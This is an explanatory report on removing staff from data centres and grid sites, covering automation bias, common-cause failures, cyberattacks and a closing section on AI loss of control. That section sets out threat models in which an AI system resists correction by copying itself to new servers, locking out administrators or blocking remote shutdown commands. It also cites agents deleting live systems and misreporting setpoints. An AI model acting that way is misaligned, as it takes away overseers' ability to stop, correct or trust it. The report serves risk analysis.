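Researchers have begun testing AI advice in simulated control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* and a related experiment used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), one group of participants worked through procedures on a screen. The other group also had an AI suggestion box, which showed the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded and gave a shortened procedure. Participants who agreed with a suggestion acknowledged it and followed the steps.

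That acknowledgement is a form of step two on the scale of automation, where the system acts only after a person approves. A click shows that somebody agreed, but not whether they looked at the plant's own readings first, and a remote operations centre that logs only approvals has the same gap in its evidence. A test for automation bias also needs some wrong suggestions, because if the advice is always right, the participant who never checks it gets the best score.

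*Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people into four groups of 23 with different amounts of help, including a rationalised set of alarms, on-screen procedures and, for the best-supported group, AI advice. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and some were staff who knew the process. Such an experiment can measure how much AI advice helps a newcomer handle a fault, but it provides little evidence about how years of such advice affect an experienced operator, because most participants had no long-practised skill to lose.

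### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge thought that operators would lose two kinds of skill, the first of which is manual control. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes a few well-judged adjustments, and the process settles there quickly. An inexperienced one overcorrects, and the process swings back and forth around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), a commentary published by the pilot-training site Inner Airmanship, quotes her warning that such an operator may set the process oscillating when taking over.

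The other is diagnosis, which depends on detailed knowledge of how the plant behaves. People learn this by operating the plant and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant has been doing in the last hour. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote supervisor called to an unfamiliar site by an alarm has no such preparation, and 15 minutes is twice the time available in the 10-megawatt hall.

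Something is usually wrong with the process when the automation hands it over to an operator, so the operator has to do something unusual. Bainbridge argued that such an operator needs more skill than one who runs the plant by hand every day, but gets less practice. The designer may also have left the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.

Since Microsoft's repairs in Sydney, software should restart the chillers after a voltage dip, so technicians will restart them by hand less often. This is an improvement for ordinary dips. But when a dip comes that the software cannot handle, the technicians on the roof will have had less practice than the 2023 team, unless drills make up for it. Staff who follow an AI's instructions, whom Meta employees described as "smart hands", would be even less able to diagnose such a fault without the AI.

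In *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch (2017) revisited Bainbridge's paper after retiring from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. He found that the problems Bainbridge had raised were still unsolved, despite decades of research and many investigations of accidents in which operators had mishandled automated systems. Accident files are a biased sample, however, because they record cases in which a person failed to make up for a failure of the automation and leave out nearly all of those in which the automation prevented an accident after a person's mistake.

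### The case for fewer people

Human error often contributes to data centre outages. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, asked 220 operators how much it had contributed to their significant outages over the past three years. Only 8% said it had not contributed at all, and the rest were split almost evenly between calling it a minor, a moderate and a major contributor. In a separate question about the forms human error took, 59% of 199 operators cited staff failing to follow procedures.

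One such error disrupted major financial markets. In late 2025, somebody made a procedural mistake while maintaining the cooling system at a CyrusOne data centre that served CME, the Chicago-based futures exchange. The chillers failed, and the outage lasted 11 hours. Human error started this cooling failure, unlike the one in Sydney.

Remote operation prevents some of these errors, such as unplugging the wrong cable. But the survey also counts incorrect procedures and design mistakes as human error, and 36% of operators named incorrect procedures. Nearly a quarter named insufficient staff. By these definitions, Sydney would count as human error because of the slow procedure, the small crew and perhaps the faulty restart software, since people wrote it. Most of these causes would remain if an operator removed all its on-site staff.

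Operators also rate investment in people slightly above investment in automation. When Donnellan and colleagues asked 382 of them which investments had done most for resilience in the past three years, 47% chose training and staffing, and 36% chose automation and controls. Plans for 2026 were closer, at 44% and 42%. However, fewer operators now report impactful outages (half did in the three years to 2025, compared with 74% in the three years to 2020), and Donnellan and colleagues think software that reroutes work automatically may be part of the reason. The Uptime Institute (2026) cautions that more automation "can cause different classes of problems".

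Microsoft's undersea trial, Project Natick, is the most striking evidence for keeping people away from the machines. The trade magazine Computing reports that 6 of 855 servers (0.7%) in the sealed vessel failed in just over two years, compared with 8 of 135 (5.9%) in a control group on land. Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives roughly the same ratio, with one-eighth the failure rate undersea. The ratio is imprecise because so few servers failed, and a standard calculation puts the failure rate on land at between about 3 and 24 times the undersea rate. But chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials.

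The cause is less certain than the effect. Microsoft filled the vessel with dry nitrogen, which corrodes equipment less than air does. It said its team's main hypotheses were the nitrogen and the absence of people to bump into components. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that the result was later attributed to the nitrogen and the sea's steady temperature. The vessel differed from the control group in all three ways at once, so the trial cannot show how much the lack of people contributed. Filling a hall on land with nitrogen would bring some of the benefit, but would also make the hall deadly to enter.

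Natick also avoided the kind of cooling failure that defeated the team in Sydney, because the cold water around the vessel carried its heat away. When a server failed, Microsoft left it off. A data hall can tolerate the loss of one server in a hundred, but not of four chillers out of five. The trial's results on how often individual servers break are a good reason not to have people walking the aisles replacing parts, but the trial did not test whether an unstaffed site can survive the failure of its cooling plant.

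### When a person's intervention makes things worse

The strongest argument for leaving reliable automation alone does not depend on people being careless. Suppose that a controller gets a fraction *p* of its decisions wrong. A supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of those errors, but also overrides a fraction *f* of the good decisions by mistake. The share of wrong decisions that remain is:

> *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

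If a controller is wrong 1% of the time, it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A fairly good supervisor might correct 80 of them but also wrongly override 5% of the 9,900 good decisions, which adds 495 mistakes and brings the total to 515. To reduce the number of mistakes, the supervisor would have to override fewer than about 0.8% of the good decisions. This gets harder as the automation becomes more reliable, and a supervisor who leaves it alone on an ordinary day is usually right to do so.

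Now suppose an emergency takes the controller outside the conditions it was built for, and it is wrong half the time. The same supervisor, with the same 80% and 5%, cuts the errors from 50 in 100 to 12 or 13. Measurements from normal operation are therefore a poor guide to whether someone should be there for an emergency. A company that looks at average performance will find that its supervisors add errors, and may remove them even though they would greatly reduce errors in an emergency.

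This calculation overstates the value of supervision because it assumes the supervisor corrects 80% of errors on both days. Bainbridge argues that the figure falls during long quiet periods, as supervisors lose practice and attention, so on the bad day they may correct only 20%. When the controller is wrong half the time, even that would cut the errors from 50 to about 42. Whether that justifies a salary depends on what each error costs. In the Sydney halls, the simple decision to turn the computers off worked, and it required authority and a temperature reading more than practised skill.

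Severe failures are too rare for a comparison of staffed and unstaffed sites to show whether removing the staff raises the risk. About one operator in 20 in the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey had had a serious or severe outage in the past three years, which is about 1.7% a year if each operator is treated as a single site. If removing the staff doubled that risk, researchers would need about 1,400 years of operation, added up across sites, from each kind of site to have a good chance of detecting the change at the usual statistical standards. EdgeConneX's 20 unstaffed sites would take 70 years to supply that. The new AI data centres, where the answer matters most, have almost no record, and Donnellan and colleagues leave them out of their analysis because most have only just opened.

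Operators can test their staff much sooner, by timing how long a night crew takes to restart several chillers at once. Davis told DatacenterDynamics that a well-scripted drill might have shown Microsoft, before the lightning struck, that it needed more people.

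## One fault or attack that hits many sites at once

A night crew that has practised restarting its own chillers is ready for trouble at one site, but it may also count on outside help, such as technicians from a nearby building or another data centre that can take over the work. A common-cause failure can remove that help because it hits the other sites at the same time.

### Why copies fail together

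Engineers usually justify spare equipment by assuming that breakdowns are independent. If a pump fails to start one time in 100, two independent pumps will both fail one time in 10,000, and three will all fail one time in a million. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, drops that assumption. It supposes that a fraction β of failures has a shared cause and affects every copy. If each of *n* copies fails with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is about:

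> ((1 − β) × *q*)ⁿ + β × *q*

If *q* is 1% and β is 10%, two pumps both fail about one time in 925, and three all fail about one time in 1,000. The third pump barely improves reliability because β × *q* stays the same however many pumps there are. AWS's three DNS Enactors had the same weakness because they all relied on one set of records.

Remotely run sites often share software versions, factory settings, suppliers and a control room, as EdgeConneX's sites did. This lets a small team install a security fix everywhere in an afternoon, but it also raises β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause.

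Separate sites can also cause a problem together even when none has broken down. Suppose a data centre is set to disconnect from the grid if the voltage dips three times in a minute. This protects the building, and one building disconnecting would hardly matter to the grid. But if 60 buildings in one area have similar settings, voltage dips from a single damaged power line can make them all disconnect within seconds.

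### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

Something close to this happened in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., published its account along with preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Matthew Wharton, 2026) contains PJM's part.

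At 7:56 a.m. part of a cable pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line. Dominion identified the apparent cause as overheating at a joint with incorrectly tightened bolts. The protection equipment correctly isolated the fault within three cycles of the alternating current, or a twentieth of a second. Breakers then reclose automatically, because many line faults, such as those caused by lightning, last only an instant. This fault was permanent, so every attempt to reclose caused another short circuit.

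| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | The breaker at each end tries again and reopens |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The breakers make their last attempts and lock open |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 07:57:40 to 07:59:55 | Dominion's equipment brings the voltage down |

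The data centres had switched to their own backup power, so their computers could keep running. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes the second group's departure to a rise in voltage caused by the first group leaving. This is plausible, but the breakers' last two attempts came only 15 and 10 seconds before the second departure, so further dips may have contributed. The recorded times are also inconsistent, because PJM's chart puts the lowest demand at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second departure.

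PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 MW, about 22% of the demand on its own network. Both drops are smaller than the two departures combined (4,069 MW), possibly because demand elsewhere was rising that morning. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), an article from the organisation that oversees grid reliability in Texas, puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, and POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through* puts it at "more than 3 GW". These lower figures may count only the first departure.

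PJM's operators ordered power stations to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes (the rules allow 30). The data centres took longer, but all the transferred demand was back on the grid within half an hour.

About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid in the same area on 10 July 2024, and again on 17 February 2025. The 2026 event was about two and a half times as large as either. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid in the United States and Canada, examined the 2024 event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). In that event too, a line with a permanent fault reclosed repeatedly, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Battery systems at some data centres counted the voltage dips and, after three in a minute, switched the building to backup power until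 someone reconnected it by hand. POWER Magazine notes that the utility's own equipment disconnected none of the demand.

The 2026 timings fit the same pattern, since the first data centres disconnected after four faults in 21 seconds. In August, though, PJM said only that the cause was probably the way the sites responded to voltage. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres "are too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

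Many sites probably stayed connected in July. Dominion gives maximum demand of about 4,250 MW for the data centres in Loudoun County and 2,190 MW for those in Prince William County. These peaks do not coincide, but the July loss was only about 60% of their sum. The sites that stayed connected may have had more tolerant settings, or the dips there may have been shallower. The demand figures suggest that a worse fault could remove much more demand.

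### Why losing demand disturbs a grid

Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to match demand from second to second. When demand drops suddenly, the surplus power speeds up the generators' heavy rotating parts. Frequency follows their speed, so it rises above the normal 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The initial rate of the rise is:

> (*f* × Δ*P*) / (2 × *E*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the surplus in megawatts and *E* is the energy stored in all the rotating machines, in megawatt-seconds. If *E* is 1.5 million, a round figure for a very large grid, losing 3,800 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.08 Hz every second until automatic controls cut the power stations' output. On a grid with a tenth of that stored energy, the same loss would raise the frequency ten times as fast.

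PJM's grid is connected to most of eastern North America, so generators over a huge area absorbed the surplus, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, a small deviation. The same loss would be much more serious on a smaller, separate grid such as that of Texas.

Voltage rises for a more local reason. Lines and transformers lose some voltage as they deliver power, and they lose more when they deliver more. Utilities compensate near large users, partly with capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. For example, a line might start at 240 kilovolts, lose 15 on the way and regain 5 from capacitors, so that users receive 230. If half the demand disappears, the loss falls to about 7.5 while the capacitors still add 5, so the remaining users receive about 237.5.

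High voltage can damage equipment, so protective devices may disconnect other sites, which removes more demand and raises the voltage again. In Virginia this cycle repeated once and then stopped. Some capacitor banks switched off automatically, nearby generators absorbed part of the excess, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. The second group of data centres disconnected 67 seconds after the first, according to Dominion's timing, so control room staff had very little time to prevent it.

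PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, and grids regularly survive the sudden loss of a large power station. Operators prepare for that by keeping enough reserve to cover the largest station, whose size they know. They had not prepared in this way for data centres. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that planning studies had not predicted any of the losses of computing demand that NERC analysed since 2022. The return of that demand is also a hazard, because thousands of megawatts reconnecting within the same few seconds would pull the grid's frequency down.

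### What regulators have done

On 4 May 2026, before the July event, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, on data centres and other "computational loads", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The alert lists seven actions. For example, grid companies should collect data centres' protection settings, test new sites as they connect, install instruments that record how sites behave during a fault, and set up direct communication with the sites' operators.

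The alert went to grid companies because data centres were not registered with NERC and so were not subject to its standards. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions about their progress by 3 August, but according to Morgan Lewis, NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the seven actions. PJM's largest loss so far came 12 days before that deadline.

Binding rules have to go through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid. On 16 July, six days before the event, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) says the problem needed more certainty than voluntary timelines could provide. It also asks for rules on which data centres must register, and for a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

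The first standards deal mostly with information and procedure. Drafts that NERC (2026) released for comment cover studies before a site connects, data for computer models, communications, coordination of protection equipment and the recording of disturbances. They do not require a minimum ability to ride through a disturbance (to stay connected while the voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal), the requirement most relevant to an event like July's. Wharton expects this to become part of a NERC standard in 2027.

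Smaller sites also fall outside the registration requirement. In May, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reported that NERC had first proposed to register facilities of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more. By October the thresholds were 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). A higher threshold spares many small operators the paperwork, but about 80 sites of 49 MW each would together match the July loss, and none would have to register.

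NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, ahead of the deadline, and so did PJM, as Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported on 2 December. PJM's include its own ride-through rules, which it justified by pointing to the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Regional operators and utilities have thus moved faster on ride-through than the national standard. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, compared several of their rules in September:

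| Operator or utility | Main requirement for a large data centre |
|---|---|
| PJM (draft) | Use at least 90% of its earlier power within 2 seconds of the voltage returning to normal |
| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator (approved) | The same 90% within 2 seconds |
| MISO, the Midwestern grid operator (draft) | The same 90%, but within 1 second |
| Dominion | Stay connected through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each |
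| AEP, a utility in PJM's area | Stay connected through at least two voltage disturbances in a row |

Whether a site stays connected to the grid can depend on the number of disturbances. Dominion's timeline for 22 July shows at least six short circuits, counting the original fault. A site built only to AEP's minimum could have disconnected from the grid at the third.

These rules will change existing sites slowly. ERCOT exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some others that had signed agreements. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) sets separate terms for projects already under way before 1 November 2026. It applies the requirements to an existing site when a modification takes it to 50 MW or more, or when PJM and the local grid owner judge the modification important enough. Many of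 the buildings that disconnected from the grid in July could therefore keep their current settings for some time.

Data centre owners understandably want to switch to backup at the first sign of trouble, because it protects expensive computers and they bear the loss if a long dip shuts them down. But the consequences of disconnecting fall on everyone else connected to the grid. Grid operators have had this problem before with wind and solar farms, many of which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of the settings on their inverters, the devices that convert their output for the grid. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. FERC's insistence on dates suggests that it does not want to rely on voluntary measures this time.

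### When the repair needs hands

The data centres in Virginia were undamaged and could rejoin the grid within half an hour. Recovery takes much longer when a shared fault also stops the machines from receiving remote instructions.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among those affected. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update made Falcon try to read a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20, which crashed Windows. Earlier updates had not used the 21st item, so the flaw had stayed hidden. The program that checked updates before release did not catch the error because it was designed on the wrong assumption that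 all 21 would be there.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts. Many of the rest needed someone to start them in a special mode and delete one file. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key, and a company that kept its keys on a crashed server had to repair that server first. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

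Delta Air Lines' chief executive said its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours of work. With a working remote connection, staff could correct all the servers at about the same time.

An unstaffed data centre would not necessarily do worse than an office full of laptops. Many servers contain a small separate computer that lets an engineer restart them and see their screens remotely, even when the main system has crashed. This works as long as the separate computer and its network do not depend on whatever has failed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing this kind of update in stages, so that a fault should show up on a small group of machines before the update reaches the rest.

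### Attacks on power systems in Ukraine and Poland

An attacker can cause a common-cause failure deliberately, by using the same access or the same weakness at several sites on the same day. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A US government alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), reports that the attackers struck three regional electricity distributors within 30 minutes of each other. They opened breakers remotely and damaged the systems the companies would have used to close them again.

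Crews went to the substations, switched to manual operation and closed the breakers, restoring supply within about six hours. One company had lost 30 substations, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The distributors had enough people who knew how to work the equipment, which still had manual controls. The computer systems took far longer to repair, and two months later all three companies were still running under constraints.

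Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland that normally have nobody on site. They also targeted a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attacks came during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concludes that the attackers' only purpose was destruction and compares the attacks to arson.

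The wind and solar farms kept generating because their local controllers do not need constant instructions, but the grid companies could no longer monitor them or send them commands. The heating plant kept supplying its customers. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but that losing the output of every affected farm would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

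That reassurance depends on how many sites the attackers reached. Each farm was too small to matter much to the grid, but an attack on several hundred would be more like the loss of a large power station. The repairs also had to take place on site, because the attackers had corrupted the built-in software of some control devices, and a remote operations centre cannot reload a device that no longer responds. CISA warned in February 2026 that such damage can be permanent when a device does not verify its built-in software. Technicians then have to bring replacement parts to each farm, and after a widespread attack the parts could run out before there was a shortage of technicians.

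AI is making attacks easier to repeat. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks used known techniques but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Persistence matters most where many small sites have the same weakness and a few people look after all of them, because an attacker with an AI agent can try every site while the staff are still fixing the first few.

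## What an AI system that resists correction would gain from sites without people

People planned the attacks in Ukraine and Poland, but some researchers also worry about AI systems that would act on their own to escape correction. A building with nobody in it seems like a good place for such a system to run, though how much it would help depends on what the system would still need from people elsewhere.

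### Passive and active loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 30 countries commissioned after a summit in 2023, describes two ways people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. In one, called passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing those decisions. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push a company to delegate more than it otherwise would.

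In active loss of control, an AI system undermines oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It may do this because somebody instructed it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Words like "resist" describe only behaviour here. The definitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refer to a system's outputs and their effects, and do not depend on whether it is conscious.

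The usual explanation for why a system might resist correction is that almost any goal is harder to reach if somebody can interfere. The 2025 edition quotes a researcher's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Some mathematical models support the idea, but a key one wrongly assumes that every way a system could generalise from its training is equally likely.

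Experiments give some support to the idea that an AI system could resist correction. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies covering eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new machines). They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings are a poor guide to the best current models. None of the eight properties covers whether AI systems could maintain the equipment they run on.

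Passive loss of control can happen with ordinary AI. An operator with no time to check a system's proposals has already given up most of the decision. The company can still take it back, but this gets harder every year if it stops training people to run the sites by hand. Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their review, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that researchers had studied it very little. For small remote teams it is probably the more immediate danger, because it arises from everyday working conditions.

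The 2026 edition lists three conditions for the active kind: the system must be able to undermine control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Removing the staff from a site changes only the opportunity, which also depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what permissions it has.

In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That reason is now weaker. Between March and October, for example, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks lasting two to four hours.

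### Degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, sorts events into three categories by their severity and how hard the harm is to interrupt. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

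Apollo's researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on. Eight of these were bounded, and the other four ended in human extinction. In one bounded scenario, which resembles the worry about unstaffed infrastructure, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

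All 12 scenarios were at or above the $1.4 billion line, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats deviation as short of loss of control. By that standard, none of the failures described in earlier sections was a loss of control.

| Event | Could people still direct, correct or stop the system? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database, 2026 | Not during the deletion, which took seconds, but the hosting company recovered the data | Deviation |
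| Amazon's Kiro reportedly deletes an environment, 2025 | Yes, though the interruption lasted 13 hours | Deviation |
| Waymo's cars stall in San Francisco, 2025 | Partly, since staff answered too slowly but could suspend the service | Deviation, with a passive element |
| Agents misreport setpoints at Joo and Kim's test plant, 2026 | Yes, because the control system's log showed the real commands | Deviation at most |
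| AWS, CrowdStrike and the Virginia data centres | Only after a delay, which ranged from minutes to days | Off the scale, since no AI model caused them |

The last row shows why cost is an unreliable sign that an AI system was out of control. A failure like CrowdStrike's can easily cost more than $1.4 billion with no AI model involved.

The scale also cannot place an event that is mild but very hard to end, because Apollo's researchers used the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence. An example that matters for empty buildings is a program that keeps copying itself between neglected servers but does little damage. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this possibility to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

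Policy documents define loss of control differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that would include the PocketOS case, in which nobody had directed the agent to delete anything. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that this reading cannot be right, because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the European market. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* required "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which brings it closer to including Apollo's bounded category.

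The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 instead. Isolated incidents in live systems count as level 2, and consistent patterns across different companies count as level 3. Two agents deleted live systems at two companies, which could fit either level. Level 4 adds measurable harm, which PocketOS suffered, but it also lists widespread incidents and signs of strategic concealment, and there is no evidence of either in these cases.

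### Dependence on people as a check

The concern about unstaffed sites rests on an argument that runs as follows:

1. An AI system runs on physical equipment that needs power, repair and spare parts.
2. People provide these things.
3. People can therefore stop a system by withholding them, and a system that plans ahead has a reason not to provoke them.
4. Automating sites and supply chains reduces the number of people whose work the system needs.
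5. Automation therefore makes a system that resists correction harder to stop.

An AI system certainly needs equipment, but it is not tied to one building. An AI model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run copies elsewhere, so cutting the power at one site stops only the copies there. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what it was told were its own files to a new server. The report also found that models could not yet reliably get through steps such as the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. A system that did get past them would not have to persuade any technicians to help, because a cloud company's technicians maintain the servers for every customer who pays.

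People still provide the upkeep. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, points out in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but without farmers they would sit unused.

However, withholding maintenance is a slow way to shut down a site. In Microsoft's undersea data centre trial, 5.9% of the comparison servers on land failed in about two years. At that rate, about six in seven would still be working after five years if the power and cooling kept running. AI chips run hotter and may fail faster. Power and cooling would probably fail first, since one brief voltage dip in Sydney left 13 chillers needing a manual restart. An abandoned data centre would run until the first disturbance its software could not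 handle, which might come the next day or many months later.

Withholding maintenance is also hard to direct at a single AI system. A technician who replaces a fan does not know which programs the server is running, so the staff would have to stop maintaining the whole building and cut off every customer in it. They would first have to know that something was wrong.

A person in the building can quickly cut the power by opening a breaker. A site loses this check when its last employee leaves, though it still needs almost as much upkeep. EdgeConneX's empty buildings, for example, still relied on technicians on call. The operator of an empty site relies instead on remote commands, which usually travel through software. In the attack on Polish wind and solar farms, grid companies lost the ability to command farms that were still generating. An AI system with the same access as those attackers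 could in principle block commands in the same way, unless the operator had a separate means of cutting the power.

Two kinds of automation make an AI system harder to stop, though neither makes it more likely to resist. Removing staff from a site weakens people's ability to stop the system quickly, and some small sites already run without staff. Automating the supply chain would also weaken their ability to stop it in the long run, but that automation is far from complete.

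### What a system would need in order to run without people

In January 2026, also on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a test for the end point. An AI population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to keep the power on, repair and replace the buildings and chips, and eventually mine quartz, make silicon wafers and build more chips and power stations.

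| Need | What machines did in 2026 | What still took people |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Batteries and generators took over automatically | Refuelling, repairs |
| The grid | Breakers cleared faults and reclosed | Mending lines, replacing damaged equipment |
| Cooling | Software held or chose setpoints | Cleaning, recalibration, restarting locked chillers |
| Server repair | Robots were on trial at Meta | Most cable, memory and disk work |
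| Software repair | The best agent fixed 64% of test faults | The rest, and undoing forbidden changes |
| Chip manufacture | Machines did much of the routine work | Setting up, adjusting and fixing the machines |
| Raw materials | Machines did most of the digging and hauling | Jobs at scattered sites that machines could not finish |
| Robots for all of this | Factories made thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands | Nearly all the work such robots would take over |

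Software repair and cooling are the most advanced, and chips and raw materials are the furthest behind. The evidence for chips and raw materials is weaker than for the other entries. It comes mainly from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, who said he did not know the chip industry well enough to have a strong view. Cotra said somebody should map how automated each step is. She guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed.

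The steps depend on one another, so an average level of automation is misleading. If machines could do 99% of the work at every stage but a person had to connect one cable, production would stop without that person. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because a person who carries boxes to a robot is cheaper than a robot that can walk.

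### How soon that could happen

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough, and that better models could fix this. Lee thinks their hands are too crude and they break too often. He cites Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. It has grown a great deal since, but most places still have no delivery robots.

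If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, the total made would pass 1 million in the seventh year, 10 million in the tenth and 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more, so he and Cotra do not differ much about growth once it begins. They disagree about whether it has begun, because Lee does not think any existing robot can do what a person's body can.

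Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on these workers' tasks, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is more persuasive for the steps that limit chip production, where the financial incentive is strongest, than for the work of the thousands of minor suppliers a factory also relies on.

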